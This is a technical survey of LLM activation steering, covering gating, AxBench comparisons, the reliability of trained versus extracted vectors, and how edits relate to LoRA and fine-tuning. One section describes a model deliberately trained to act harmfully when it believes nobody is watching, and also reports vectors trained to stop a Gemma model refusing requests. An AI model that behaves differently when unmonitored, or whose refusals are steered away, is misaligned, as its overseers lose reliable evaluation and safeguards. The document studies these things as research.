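*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) reports that prompting and supervised fine-tuning beat steering at inserting concepts but fail at removing them. Removal also offers another way to limit damage, because most text contains nothing to remove and can be left unedited. Dynamically scaled activation steering, a method from Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, relies on this for its gates, which keep edits at several layers from adding up.

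Let $T(h)$ be the edited state that some steering method would produce at a layer. The gate $q(h)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that mixes the original and edited states:

$$h' = (1 - q(h))\,h + q(h)\,T(h), \qquad q(h) = \sigma(\theta \cdot h + c)$$

For an added vector, this simplifies to $h + q(h)\,\alpha v$, so the gate multiplies the strength. If $q$ is 0.9 for a token in an insult and 0.05 for a token in a recipe, the first receives 90% of the vector and the second 5%.

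Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues fit a gate by averaging the hidden states of each sentence and training a classifier to tell 32 toxic sentences from 32 neutral ones. They use sentence averages because the individual tokens have no toxicity labels. During generation, however, they apply the gate to each token separately.

The steering edit is fitted to sentence averages, in which many harmless words dilute a few toxic ones. In Gemma 2 2B, the average distance between clearly toxic and clearly harmless tokens was 2.84 times the distance between the sentence averages. A gated edit therefore works better at strengths above 1.

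In the end-to-end version, which trains the gates together with the LinEAS maps, the full loss with its penalty for changing neutral sentences is

$$L = L_{\text{LinEAS}} + \gamma \sum_{\ell} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert \hat h_i^{(\ell)} - h_i^{(\ell)} \rVert^2$$

Here $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the average state of neutral sentence $i$ at layer $\ell$ without the edits, and $\hat h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the average state with them. The number of neutral sentences is now $n$, and $\gamma$ is 1. The gate function can be the sigmoid $\sigma$, as above, or a ReLU, which is zero for negative inputs and has no upper limit.

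The experiments edit the attention outputs and compare the methods at similar levels of damage. For each method, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues chose the strength with the least toxic output among those that raised perplexity on Wikipedia by at most 5% and lowered MMLU accuracy by at most 3%. The resulting toxicity on the TET prompts was:

| Edit | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 7B |
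|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.50% | 18.53% | 29.39% |
| Difference of means | 13.67% | 4.51% | 14.19% |
| Difference of means, gated | 8.64% | 3.48% | 9.79% |
| LinEAS | 9.78% | 6.50% | 15.57% |
| LinEAS, gates fitted separately | 3.98% | 2.26% | 12.80% |
| LinEAS, gates trained jointly (ReLU) | 5.18% | 1.64% | 12.89% |
| LinEAS, gates trained jointly (sigmoid) | 6.11% | 0.91% | 14.83% |

The unsteered figures are higher than in the earlier LinEAS results, so the two sets of numbers are not comparable. Gating reduced toxicity in every case. In Gemma 2 2B, the unsteered model had a perplexity of 14.81. The difference of means left it about the same with gating (14.78) and raised it to 15.52 without gating. Both versions lowered MMLU accuracy from 53.1% to 51.8%. Training the gates jointly with the maps worked better than fitting them separately in Gemma, but slightly or clearly worse in the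 two Qwen models.

Gating makes high strengths safer on neutral text, but it still requires choosing a strength. Here, the strength was chosen using the same measurements that appear in the results. The extra computation slowed generation by 2 to 6% compared with ungated steering.

Perplexity on Wikipedia and MMLU accuracy both measure the effect on text that needs no steering, where the gates should stay nearly closed. A demonstration that steered a model away from bananas instead of toxic content suggests that fluency can still suffer where the gates open. The model with an ungated difference-of-means vector drifted into programming when given the start of a story about an old man in a forest, while the gated model continued the story. But when given a sentence about a monkey that loves bananas, the gated model avoided bananas by producing nonsense about numbered text files.

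## Are trained edits more reliable than extracted vectors?

A steering vector can have a good average effect and still be unreliable. Suppose we try two vectors on ten prompts and measure how far each one moves the model towards the intended answer. One moves it by 1 on every prompt. The other moves it by 3 on six prompts and by −2 on the remaining four. Both average 1, but the second vector backfires on four prompts. Reliability also depends on how well a vector works on new prompts, including differently worded ones, and on how sensitive it is to the choice of layer and strength. For trained vectors, researchers have mostly measured the average effect.

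### The average effect on AxBench

The best-known comparison of average performance is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). It uses 500 concept descriptions for each of four sites: layers 10 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B, and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B. For each concept, the training data contain 72 answers from GPT-4o mini that include the concept and 72 ordinary answers that Gemma wrote to other instructions. A judge model gives each steered answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for concept presence ($c$), instruction following ($i$) and fluency ($f$). *AxBench* chooses the steering strength on five of the ten test instructions and computes the score on the other five.

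The overall score of an answer is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

$$s = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

An answer scores 0 if any of its ratings is 0, so a fluent and helpful answer that never mentions the concept scores 0. An answer rated 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5. An average of 0.3 can therefore mean that four answers in five scored 0 and the fifth scored 1.5.

These are the scores at layer 10 of the smaller model and layer 20 of the larger one. They combine results from the AxBench paper, from Wu and colleagues' later experiments with RePS, and from *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*:

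| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.322 |
| Vector trained by imitation at a fixed strength of 1 | 0.072 | 0.024 |
| Vector trained with BiPO | 0.199 | 0.217 |
| Vector trained by imitation at random strengths | 0.663 | 0.788 |
| Vector trained with RePS | 0.756 | 0.892 |
| Prompt-only vector, imitation | 0.758 | 0.859 |
| Prompt-only vector, preference loss | 0.803 | 0.905 |
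| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.777 |
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 |

The best trained vectors score more than 2.5 times as high as difference-of-means vectors. They also beat prompting in the smaller model, but not in the larger one.

But a trained vector can also do much worse than an extracted one. The vector trained at a fixed strength of 1 scores less than a quarter as much as the difference of means in the smaller model and less than a tenth as much in the larger one. It has the same form as the vector trained at random strengths, and both are trained to imitate answers that contain the concept, so the random strengths probably explain much of the gap between their scores. However, the two results come from different papers with separate searches for training settings.

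The failed vector did capture some information about its concept. When Wu and colleagues used it to detect the concept in texts, it did nearly as well as the difference of means. The problem may be how AxBench sets the steering strength. The benchmark multiplies each vector by the chosen factor and by the largest activation the vector produces on a set of texts. This may make a vector trained only at a strength of 1 far too strong or too weak.

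BiPO also scores below the difference of means here, although it gave good results for personas and relationship-seeking. A difference in training may have contributed to the low score. The formula in the RePS paper multiplies BiPO's vector by a number drawn from between −1 and 1, whereas Cao and colleagues used only −1 or 1. If the code follows the formula, many training steps used a much weaker vector than Cao and colleagues intended.

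### Is the extracted baseline too weak?

The difference of means might do better with more closely matched texts. In the pairs that Panickssery and colleagues used, the two texts differ by a single letter. In AxBench, GPT-4o mini wrote the texts with the concept and Gemma wrote the texts without it, in response to different instructions. The average difference therefore also includes differences in style between the two models and in topic between the two sets of instructions. The RePS paper adds matching answers without the concept, but it reuses AxBench's difference-of-means scores instead of recomputing them from the new pairs.

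A weak baseline can improve a lot, as sparse autoencoders did. Their features scored 0.191 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B in the original benchmark. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* lists a later result of 0.546 at the same site, from work on selecting better features. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) reports a score close to LoRA's after using labelled data to select and label the features. Better pairs could plausibly raise the difference-of-means score too, although it would have to more than double to match the trained vectors.

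A comparison within the AxBench paper avoids some of these doubts. It includes ReFT-r1, a single trained vector that edits the same layer as the difference of means and learns from the same texts. ReFT-r1 has to do two jobs at once, detecting the concept and making the target answers likely. During training, it sets its own strength from the $k$ largest activations in the text:

$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \max(h_j \cdot w, 0)\Big)\, w$$

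ReFT-r1 scored 0.633 in the smaller model and 0.630 in the larger one, about twice the score of the difference of means. When Wu and colleagues varied the steering strength, ReFT-r1 had the highest concept score of the steering methods at every level of instruction-following, so its advantage does not depend on a particular choice of strength. The gain is also spread over many concepts. In concept-by-concept comparisons with the sparse autoencoders, ReFT-r1 won 82% of the time, compared with 59% for the difference of means.

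So training raises the average effect on this task, though the exact margin is uncertain. The task suits training well because the benchmark supplies dozens of examples of the kind of answer that the judge scores highly. The overall score also doesn't measure damage to other abilities, such as the near-total loss of arithmetic under trained full-sequence vectors.

### LoReFT edits four layers

In AxBench, LoReFT edits four layers, while each vector in the table acts at one. AxBench labels each result with a single layer, such as 10 or 20, but Wu and colleagues say in the RePS paper that they apply ReFT and LoRA to four layers, following AxBench. The scores fit this description, since LoReFT's barely change between the two sites in each model (0.701 to 0.722 and 0.777 to 0.764), whereas the vectors' scores drop sharply at the later layer.

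The RePS experiments retrained LoReFT and LoRA with random strengths, which allows a somewhat fairer comparison. All the edits below learned by imitation:

| Model and site | Vector, one layer | LoReFT, four layers | LoRA, four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | 0.663 | 0.768 | 0.710 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.568 | 0.790 | 0.723 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 0.788 | 0.722 | 0.578 |
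| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 0.580 | 0.725 | 0.549 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | 1.219 | 0.714 | 0.943 |
| Gemma 3 27B, layer 24 | 1.228 | 0.129 | 0.974 |

In the Gemma 2 models, LoReFT's main advantage is that it avoids the drop in performance caused by a badly chosen layer. A vector at a late layer scores much lower than LoReFT, but a vector at layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter model scores higher. In the Gemma 3 models, the single vector scores far higher than LoReFT. RePS training raised LoReFT's score in the largest model to 0.436, still only about a third of the score of the vector trained with the same loss.

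This does not mean that editing four layers caused the collapse. LoRA also edits four layers, and it scored higher in the Gemma 3 models than in the Gemma 2 models. LoReFT also differs from the vector in its rank, in adapting to the hidden state and in editing only prompt tokens, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of the number of layers. Wu and colleagues suggest that a wider search over settings might help, although they already did 168 training runs for each combination of method and loss in the Gemma 3 models. PIVOT's comparison with layer 20 is also inconclusive, because its single-layer baseline may have been weak. The results do show that a more flexible edit at more layers is not necessarily more reliable.

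### How often extracted vectors backfire

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how often difference-of-means vectors work against their purpose. They used Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's personality and attitudes. They built each vector from 250 examples and tested it on 500 others. For each question $x$, they compared the model's scores for the answer that shows the behaviour, $y^+$, and the answer that does not, $y^-$:

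$$m(x) = \text{logit}(y^+ \mid x) - \text{logit}(y^- \mid x)$$

Steering backfires on a question when the vector lowers $m$. It backfired on about a third of all questions. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets, so in the worst dataset the vector was as likely to hurt as to help. Even a fall in $m$ from 4 to 3.9 counts as backfiring, although the model would still give the intended answer.

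Changing the training prompts did not make extracted vectors reliable. Braun and colleagues tried seven prompt formats, which varied in whether they included an instruction, worked examples or the answer at the end. The resulting vectors sometimes pointed in very different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but they performed about equally well on average and did poorly on the same datasets. Steering was more likely to fail on datasets where the differences within pairs of recorded states pointed in many directions, and where the states with and without the behaviour overlapped along the vector.

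*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* argues that steering vectors are unreliable because adding one constant vector is too simple an edit to capture a behaviour that the model represents non-linearly. A trained vector is also constant, so training could remove only some of the failures.

To first order, a small vector $v$ changes $m(x)$ by about $g(x)\cdot v$, where $g(x)$ is the gradient of $m(x)$ with respect to the hidden state, so $v$ backfires on the questions where this product is negative. Suppose three questions have the gradients $(1,2)$, $(1,-2)$ and $(1,0)$. The vector $(1,1)$ changes $m$ by 3, −1 and 1, so it backfires on the second question. The vector $(1,0)$ raises $m$ by 1 on all three. Training can find this vector because it follows the sum of the gradients, while the difference of means doesn't use the gradients. But if two questions have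 the gradients $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, any vector that helps one of them hurts the other.

A preference loss also gives more weight to failures. Its update includes the factor $1-\sigma(\text{margin})$, which is 0.73 when the margin is −1 but only 0.05 when it is 3, so a question where the vector backfires counts about fifteen times as much as one where it already works well.

These are reasons to expect fewer failures from trained vectors, but the evidence is thin. The studies of BiPO, RePS, LinEAS and PIVOT report average scores, toxicity rates or hit rates. A hit rate of 88% does not show whether the model, without steering, would have made the right move in some of the other 12% of cases. Braun and colleagues expect their findings to apply to BiPO, but they did not test this. Their datasets already contain the matched answers that BiPO needs, so the experiment would be fairly easy to run.

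### Trained vectors and number puzzles

Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) come closer to a count of this kind in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*. They trained a tiny 3-million-parameter model to reach a target by combining six given numbers. With 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, one solution is 10 × 50 − 75. The model writes out its search, including where it abandons an attempt and backtracks, and ends with a final expression. Without steering, this expression is correct in 71% of the test problems.

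A linear classifier could predict from the hidden states whether the answer would be correct. By the end of the search, its AUROC was about 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Nwadike and colleagues then looked for a direction that would make the model solve more problems. They took one set of vectors from the classifiers and another from differences of means. For a third set, they used gradient descent to make a correct final expression more likely. When they added the vectors to attention heads, the answers to 256 test problems changed as follows:

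| Vector | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by gradient descent | 5 | 3 |
| Difference of means | 5 | 4 |
| Classifier weights, all heads | 3 | 7 |

None of these differences is convincing. If a vector changed eight answers and was equally likely to fix or spoil each one, a split at least as uneven as 5 to 3 would occur about 73% of the time. Steering at more points in the search changed more answers, but mostly for the worse. In this test, neither vector really worked, and the trained one was no more reliable than the extracted one.

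The counts also cannot be compared with the one-third rate for personality questions, because Nwadike and colleagues count only changed answers. A vector can make the right answer less likely without changing the model's final answer.

The training signal may explain part of the failure. Nwadike and colleagues computed the loss only on the final expression, after the unsteered model had written the search. In use, the vector also changes the search that follows it. Some puzzles share a solution, but the test problems have many different ones, so a fixed vector cannot supply them all. To help more widely, it would have to improve the search, which this loss does not reward. Sinii and colleagues instead rewarded complete solutions written with the vector switched on. Their vectors greatly improved accuracy, though in much larger models.

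### Learning from a single example

Vectors trained on a single example give a stricter test of transfer, because any success on other prompts must come from generalisation. In 2025, researchers tried this on a model that its developers had deliberately trained to misbehave. In fictional scenarios, it chose a harmful option when the scenario implied that nobody was monitoring it, and a harmless one otherwise. The researchers trained each vector on one scenario in which the model behaved well. Adding the vector should make the model's choices harmful, and subtracting it should make them harmless. Their best vector changed the following shares of choices in the test scenarios:

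| Edit | Unsteered choice | Changed choices | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector added | harmless | 93.4% | yes |
| Vector subtracted | harmful | 83.4% | yes |
| Vector subtracted | harmless | 1.1% | no |
| Vector added | harmful | 15.9% | no |

The last two rows are failure rates for a trained vector, though again they cover only changes large enough to alter the choice. Someone who subtracts the vector to make the model safer would rarely turn a harmless choice into a harmful one. In this case, training found a usable direction after extraction had failed to. An earlier difference-of-means vector, also built only from scenarios in which the model behaved well, made the model choose harmful options both when added and when subtracted.

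In the same experiments, the results depended heavily on the training example, and the figures above are for the best of several vectors. In another test, the researchers trained 24 vectors to stop a small Gemma model from refusing requests, each on one example and with the same settings. The best worked on nearly all the test requests, but only three worked on more than 70% of them. Averaging over hundreds of pairs gives more consistent vectors. Braun and colleagues report that difference-of-means vectors built from different random samples of 200 or more examples are almost identical, while those built from 5 to 30 examples vary widely.

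A vector can also generalise to the wrong thing. When someone begins Gemma's answer with a false claim, such as that Einstein was best known as a musician, the model tends to write "Just kidding!" and correct itself. Vectors trained to prevent this also removed the phrase on other prompts, but the model then switched to correct information without warning instead of continuing the false story. A difference-of-means vector had the same effect.

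### Reworded prompts and hostile users

Rewording a question can also defeat steering. Le and Le (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, replaced words with synonyms or introduced typing errors, keeping the meaning roughly the same, and searched for versions on which a steered model would no longer favour the target answer. They tested the difference of means, two other extraction methods and ODESteer, which learns to adapt its edit to each input. Averaged over four personas, the search succeeded this often:

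| Model | Difference of means | ODESteer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 79% | 86% |
| Qwen3 14B | 89% | 81% |
| Qwen3 30B | 83% | 84% |

The learned edit was no more robust overall. But ODESteer is trained on recorded hidden states rather than the model's answers, so the result provides little evidence about vectors trained on preferences or rewards.

The high success rates also overstate the problem. The search looks for the most damaging wording, which ordinary users would rarely use. It selects wording that lowers the probability of the target answer, so a rewording may succeed by changing which answer the model favors, without weakening the vector at all. In the 30-billion-parameter model, the target answer was about as likely without steering as with it, so the vectors had almost no effect for a rewording to remove. A better measure is the share of questions on which the vector still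 pushes in the intended direction after the rewording, which Le and Le report fell by as much as 64%.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether vectors trained on the model's answers still work when users try to talk the model out of complying. They trained vectors for 20 simple rules about the output and used negative strengths to suppress the corresponding behaviour. They scored the answers from 0 to 2 for compliance, fluency and following the rest of the request. In Gemma 3 12B, the RePS vectors scored 0.870 and the vectors trained by imitation scored 0.728, compared with 0.427 for an instruction placed before the user's message and 0.171 for one placed after it. The experiment did not include extracted vectors, which might work equally well against such users because they also act on the hidden states whatever the user writes.

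### Sensitivity to strength, layer and training settings

Extracted vectors are more sensitive to strength than to any other setting. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) used differences of means to control the topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity of summaries. The study covered thirteen models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, summarizing chat conversations, news and scientific articles. In Llama 3 8B, steering sentiment at strengths between −1.5 and 1.5 left the summaries about as close to human-written references as before. Beyond a strength of 2 in either direction, quality fell substantially in every model.

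As the vector got stronger, the models' summaries first included invented facts that suited the requested property, especially for sentiment, and then repeated words associated with it. A fluency score might catch the repetition but not the invented facts. Larger models tolerated stronger vectors. Models trained to avoid toxicity produced almost none until the vector was strong enough to ruin the text.

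The useful range of steering strengths can be narrow. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, average sentiment was −0.08 with a neutral prompt, 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2. A prompt asking for a positive summary raised average sentiment to 0.27 with negligible damage. Combining a vector with a prompt reduces the strength needed. In Gemma 3 12B, a vector at strength 0.5 with a matching prompt shifted sentiment about as far as the vector alone did at 1.5.

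Trained vectors also damage text when they are too strong, as PIVOT's did above a strength of 2, but they seem less sensitive to the choice of layer. On AxBench, moving from the earlier to the later site lowered the score of difference-of-means vectors by 40% in the smaller Gemma 2 model and 51% in the larger one, while RePS vectors lost 20% and 30%. The two sites were tested on different concepts, but prompting scores almost the same on both sets, so the later concepts are probably not much harder. Choosing the layer automatically does not always help extracted vectors. Le and Le found that rewording the examples used for extraction could shift the recommended layer by as many as 17 positions.

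Training requires a learning rate, a number of epochs and a starting value, none of which a difference of means needs, and some edits are more sensitive to these settings than others. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, prompt-only vectors worked with a wider range of learning rates for the strength than full-sequence vectors did. For the Gemma 2 models, Wu and colleagues searched for good settings before the main experiment, using 72 training runs for each combination of method and loss. Someone who trains a single vector without such a search could easily get a result closer to 0.072 than to 0.756, and would then have done better with a difference of means.

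## Where trained edits become ordinary fine-tuning

Training a vector on a dataset of answers and adding it at every layer and every token is close to fine-tuning. The obvious difference is that the model's weights stay frozen, but if the vector is constant, a developer can write it into the weights and get the same output as when it is added separately.

### Which edits fit into the weights

A layer ends by adding the feed-forward output to the residual stream. Let $u$ be the stream just before that step, $m$ the activations inside the feed-forward part, and $W_d$ the matrix that maps them back to the stream's width. The layer's output is $h = u + W_d m$. Adding a constant vector $v$ at every position gives

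$$h + v = u + (W_d m + v)$$

so $v$ acts as a bias on the feed-forward output. Many current models have no bias there, so the developer has to create one, but afterwards the model runs without any steering code. Apart from rounding, it produces the same probabilities as the steered model.

Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 normalise the feed-forward output before adding it to the residual stream. This normalisation would rescale a bias on $W_d$ by a factor that varies from token to token, so in these models the bias has to come after the normalisation.

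A map that depends on the hidden state does not fit so easily. Write the edit as $h + Mh$, where $M$ is a low-rank matrix. Then

$$(I + M)(u + W_d m) = u + Mu + (I + M)W_d m$$

The last term only requires replacing $W_d$ with the new matrix $(I+M)W_d$. But $u$ reaches the output through the skip connection, where no weight matrix multiplies it, so the layer has no matrix that could be changed to add $Mu$.

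The later layers could store the edit instead. Every later matrix that reads from the stream would absorb $I+M$, and every later matrix that writes to it would absorb the inverse. In a transformer without normalisation, this would be exact whenever the inverse exists. With normalisation, the rewritten model would only approximate the edited one, because normalisation divides each state by its length, and $I+M$ changes that length by a different factor for each token. Storing a few directions this way would also mean changing nearly every matrix above the edit.

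Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, derive a simpler version of this result. If an edit turns $x$ into $x + Ax + c$, a later matrix $W$ computes

$$W(x + Ax + c) = (W + WA)x + Wc$$

This is a LoRA-style update $WA$ plus a bias, and the rank of $WA$ is at most the rank of $A$. However, the proof assumes a network without residual connections. In the paper's method, $A$ also changes from input to input, so there is no single update to store.

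Prompt-only edits can't be merged into the weights either, even when the vector is constant. A bias applies to every token, so it can't act on the last two tokens of the prompt without also acting on the answer.

### DiReFT and LoRA, term by term

DiReFT is the low-rank map without LoReFT's orthonormality constraint. LoRA replaces the output $W_0x$ of a frozen matrix with $W_0x + BAx$, where $A$ and $B$ are small trained matrices. The two formulas line up closely:

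| | LoRA on a matrix $W_0$ | DiReFT after a layer |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | $W_0x + BAx$ | $h + W_2^\top(W_1h + b)$ |
| Frozen part | $W_0x$ | $h$ |
| What it reads | the input of one matrix, through $A$ | the whole stream, through $W_1$ |
| What it writes to | the output of that matrix, through $B$ | the whole stream, through $W_2^\top$ |
| Constant term | usually none | $W_2^\top b$ |
| Tokens | all | a chosen set |
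| After training | merges into $W_0$ | stays separate |

If we imagine an identity matrix applied to the residual stream after each layer, DiReFT is exactly LoRA on that matrix, plus a bias. Both methods use a low-rank update, but they differ in where they act, which tokens they act on, and what happens after training.

DiReFT also has fewer parameters than LoRA at the same rank, because the inner width of a feed-forward layer is larger than the width of the stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, the stream width is 4,096 and the feed-forward width is 14,336. Rank-8 LoRA on $W_d$ therefore has $8 \times (4{,}096 + 14{,}336) = 147{,}456$ parameters, while rank-8 DiReFT has 65,544. LoRA usually covers several matrices per layer, which adds more parameters.

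A LoRA update can also act as a steering vector. If all the inputs to a matrix share a large constant part $\bar x$, and $Ax$ depends mostly on this part, then $BAx \approx BA\bar x$, which is the same vector for every token. For example, if $A$ has rank 1 and picks out a coordinate that always lies between 9.9 and 10.1, the update's size varies by only 1% in either direction. One can test for this by replacing each LoRA update with its average over many tokens. If the behaviour survives, the fine-tuned model is effectively a steered model.

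### When an edit can imitate a weight update

Adila and colleagues ask more generally when an edit to the hidden states can do what fine-tuning does. They compare the effects of small changes. In a feed-forward part without gates, the output is $y = W_d\,\phi(W_u h)$, where $\phi$ is a non-linear function. Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of the slopes of $\phi$ at the current input. To first order, changing the state by $\Delta h$ gives

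$$\Delta y \approx W_d D W_u\,\Delta h$$

and changing the two weight matrices gives

$$\Delta y \approx W_d D\,\Delta W_u\,h + \Delta W_d\,m$$

An edit $\Delta h$ to the state $h$ has the same effect as a change $\Delta W_u$ to $W_u$ if $W_u\Delta h = \Delta W_u h$. In one dimension, suppose that $W_u$ is 2 and fine-tuning raises it by 0.2. The matching edit is 0.3 for a state of 3 and 0.6 for a state of 6. Because this edit grows with the state, a linear map can supply it but a constant vector cannot.

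The first formula has no counterpart to the term $\Delta W_d\,m$. Adila and colleagues conclude that it is better to edit after the feed-forward part, where an edit can contribute this term directly. The models they have in mind use a gated feed-forward part, in which two matrices take $h$ as input. The formulas still correspond term by term, but a single $\Delta h$ then has to reproduce the effect of changing both matrices at once, and a simple edit may not be able to do so.

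An edit can be applied before or after the skip connection adds the residual stream back. If applied before, it acts only on the feed-forward output and cannot respond to what attention and earlier layers have put into the stream. For example, if the feed-forward output were always zero, a linear map of it with a bias could produce only a constant vector, while a map of the whole stream could still adapt to the token.

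Adila and colleagues support this with a measurement from a small Llama 3.2 model, in which the feed-forward outputs are 40 to 70% as large as the whole layer's output. This is rather weak support, because they measured the size of the outputs, not of the changes fine-tuning makes to them.

They also calculate how well an edit after the skip connection can replace one before it. Let the columns of $X$ be the feed-forward outputs for a set of examples, the columns of $Y$ the stream just before they join it, and $A_p$ the map that we want to imitate. The smallest possible relative error is

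$$\min_A \frac{\lVert A(X+Y) - A_pX\rVert^2}{\lVert A_pX\rVert^2} = \sum_i \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}\,\sin^2\theta_i$$

This is a least-squares result. The edit $A_pX$ consists of patterns across the examples, with strengths $\sigma_i$, and $\theta_i$ is the angle between a pattern and the closest one that a linear map of $X+Y$ can produce. If 90% of the squared strength lies in patterns at an angle of zero and 10% in patterns at 30 degrees, the error is $0.1 \times 0.25$, or 2.5%. So the edit after the skip connection loses little as long as the full stream still distinguishes the examples in the same way.

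### Results against full fine-tuning

This analysis leads to a method that places a small adapter of the form $h + W_2\,\phi(W_1h)$ after every layer. In the main experiments, $\phi$ is the identity, so the adapter is DiReFT without the bias. Adila and colleagues trained it separately on each of six tasks: yes/no reading questions, science questions, Winogrande (choosing between two words to fill a gap), two sets of mathematics problems, and ListOps (evaluating long nested expressions). The table gives the average difference from full fine-tuning in percentage points. The three low-rank methods all have rank 8.

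| Model | LoRA | ReFT, all layers | Adapter after every layer | One vector per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −2.2 | −6.5 | −0.2 | −2.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −1.7 | −10.9 | −0.7 | −4.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | +0.8 | −4.7 | −0.9 | −3.4 |

The adapter trains 0.04% of the parameters in these models, about a tenth as many as LoRA. In Llama 3.1 8B, it beat full fine-tuning by up to 1.9 points on the yes/no questions, Winogrande and ListOps. In Qwen3 4B, it did not consistently outperform LoRA, contrary to the abstract's claim.

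The average gaps are small, but some differences on individual tasks are larger. The −0.2 for Llama 3.2 1B combines a loss of 2.0 points on the yes/no questions with a gain of 1.9 on Winogrande. In Gemma 3 1B, the adapter scored 50.8% on Winogrande and full fine-tuning 51.4%. Guessing gives 50%, so neither method had learned the task, yet this result enters the average as a near match. Adila and colleagues ran full fine-tuning once per task and the other methods five times. Between runs, LoRA's Winogrande scores in the two smallest models had standard deviations of 3 to 5 points.

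The adapter's large advantage over ReFT is harder to explain by the choice of site. ReFT also edits the stream after the layer, and here it did so at every layer with the same rank. The two edits also have nearly the same form, by the algebra for DiReFT and LoReFT. The clearest remaining difference is which tokens they edit. The adapter appears to edit all of them, as a weight update would, while ReFT edited either the last prompt token or the first seven and last seven. On ListOps, which has long prompts, ReFT fell 16.9 points short of full fine-tuning in Llama 3.2 1B, and the adapter fell only 0.8 points short. This looks more like evidence for editing every token on tasks with long prompts than for a better site.

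### Sparse and all-layer edits on open-ended instructions

Adila and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 52,000 instructions and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge model prefers its answers to GPT-4 Turbo's, with a correction for length:

| Method | Rank | Win rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | | 11.49% | 0.51 |
| Adapter after every layer, non-linear | 16 | 11.34% | 0.48 |
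| Adapter after every layer, linear | 16 | 11.00% | 0.53 |
| ReFT, all layers | 16 | 10.96% | 0.43 |
| LoRA | 8 | 10.52% | 0.48 |
| LoRA | 16 | 9.59% | 0.40 |
| ReFT, four layers | 4 | 9.50% | 0.49 |

The top four results are too close to rank. The linear adapter and all-layer ReFT are practically tied, as we would expect if the two edits are equivalent in form and site.

All-layer ReFT beat sparse ReFT by about 1.5 points, a little over two standard errors if we treat the two results as independent. This suggests that editing more layers helps, but the rank also rose from 4 to 16. A run with rank 16 at four layers, or rank 4 at all layers, would have separated the effect of rank from that of layer count. Adila and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with their own method. It edits a particular site at every layer, and their results don't fully show which of those two choices matters.

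The adapter also worked with a verifiable reward. When a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model was trained on grade-school word problems, its accuracy rose from 10.2% to 84.3% with the linear adapter and 84.7% with the non-linear one, compared with 81.5% for LoRA. The starting score is suspiciously low for a model already trained to reason, and answers were limited to about 1,000 tokens, so much of the gain may come from learning to finish within that limit or to write the answer in the expected format.

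### Training weights and activations together

Adila and colleagues argue that editing activations and editing weights differ because of the skip connection, so combining them can achieve more than either alone. Suppose a one-dimensional layer outputs $x + F(x)$ and the task requires $2x + F(x)$. Fine-tuning the feed-forward output can change only the second term, giving $x + aF(x)$. Scaling the residual stream afterwards changes both terms together, giving $c(x + F(x))$. Doing both gives the target, because $2(x + \tfrac12F(x)) = 2x + F(x)$. In more dimensions, an edit to the stream can partly separate the two terms if they lie in different directions, though this may take large coefficients.

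In practice, LoRA and the adapter tend to learn the same thing when they train jointly. Early in training, the gradients of both depend on the same remaining error, and on Winogrande their main output directions nearly coincided. Adila and colleagues therefore remove from the adapter's output matrix everything that lies in the output space of LoRA:

$$W_2 \leftarrow (I - VV^\top)W_2$$

The columns of $V$ are an orthonormal basis for the column space of LoRA's matrix $B$. For example, if LoRA writes only to the first coordinate, the adapter can write only to the other coordinates.

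The gains are modest. In these results, training in both spaces does about as well as a slightly larger LoRA. The reported improvement of up to 3.8 points over either method alone seems to come from the yes/no questions in Llama 3.2 1B, where joint training scored 88.5% and rank-8 LoRA scored 84.7%. But the adapter alone scored 86.2%, and rank-16 LoRA scored 88.4%. Over the nine combinations of model and task, constrained joint training beat rank-16 LoRA five times, never by more than 0.6 points, and tied once. It lost by 5 points on Winogrande in Llama 3.2 1B, where scores vary a lot between runs.

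In *HEFT*, Hill (2025) trained LoRA on the yes/no questions, merged it into the weights of Llama 2 7B, and then trained a rank-4 LoReFT edit at layer 15. Three epochs of each gave 85.17% accuracy, compared with 85.05% for 20 epochs of LoRA alone and 83.36% for 20 epochs of LoReFT alone. The lead over LoRA is four correct answers out of 3,270 questions. LoRA alone may have needed fewer than 20 epochs, and the paper gives no result for it after three, so it is unclear how much the LoReFT stage added.

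### How far constant vectors go

By the folding argument, a model with a trained vector at every layer is a fine-tuned model in which only the biases have changed. Sinii and colleagues used rewards to train such vectors, which came within a point of full fine-tuning on mathematics problems in both Qwen and Llama when answers were sampled.

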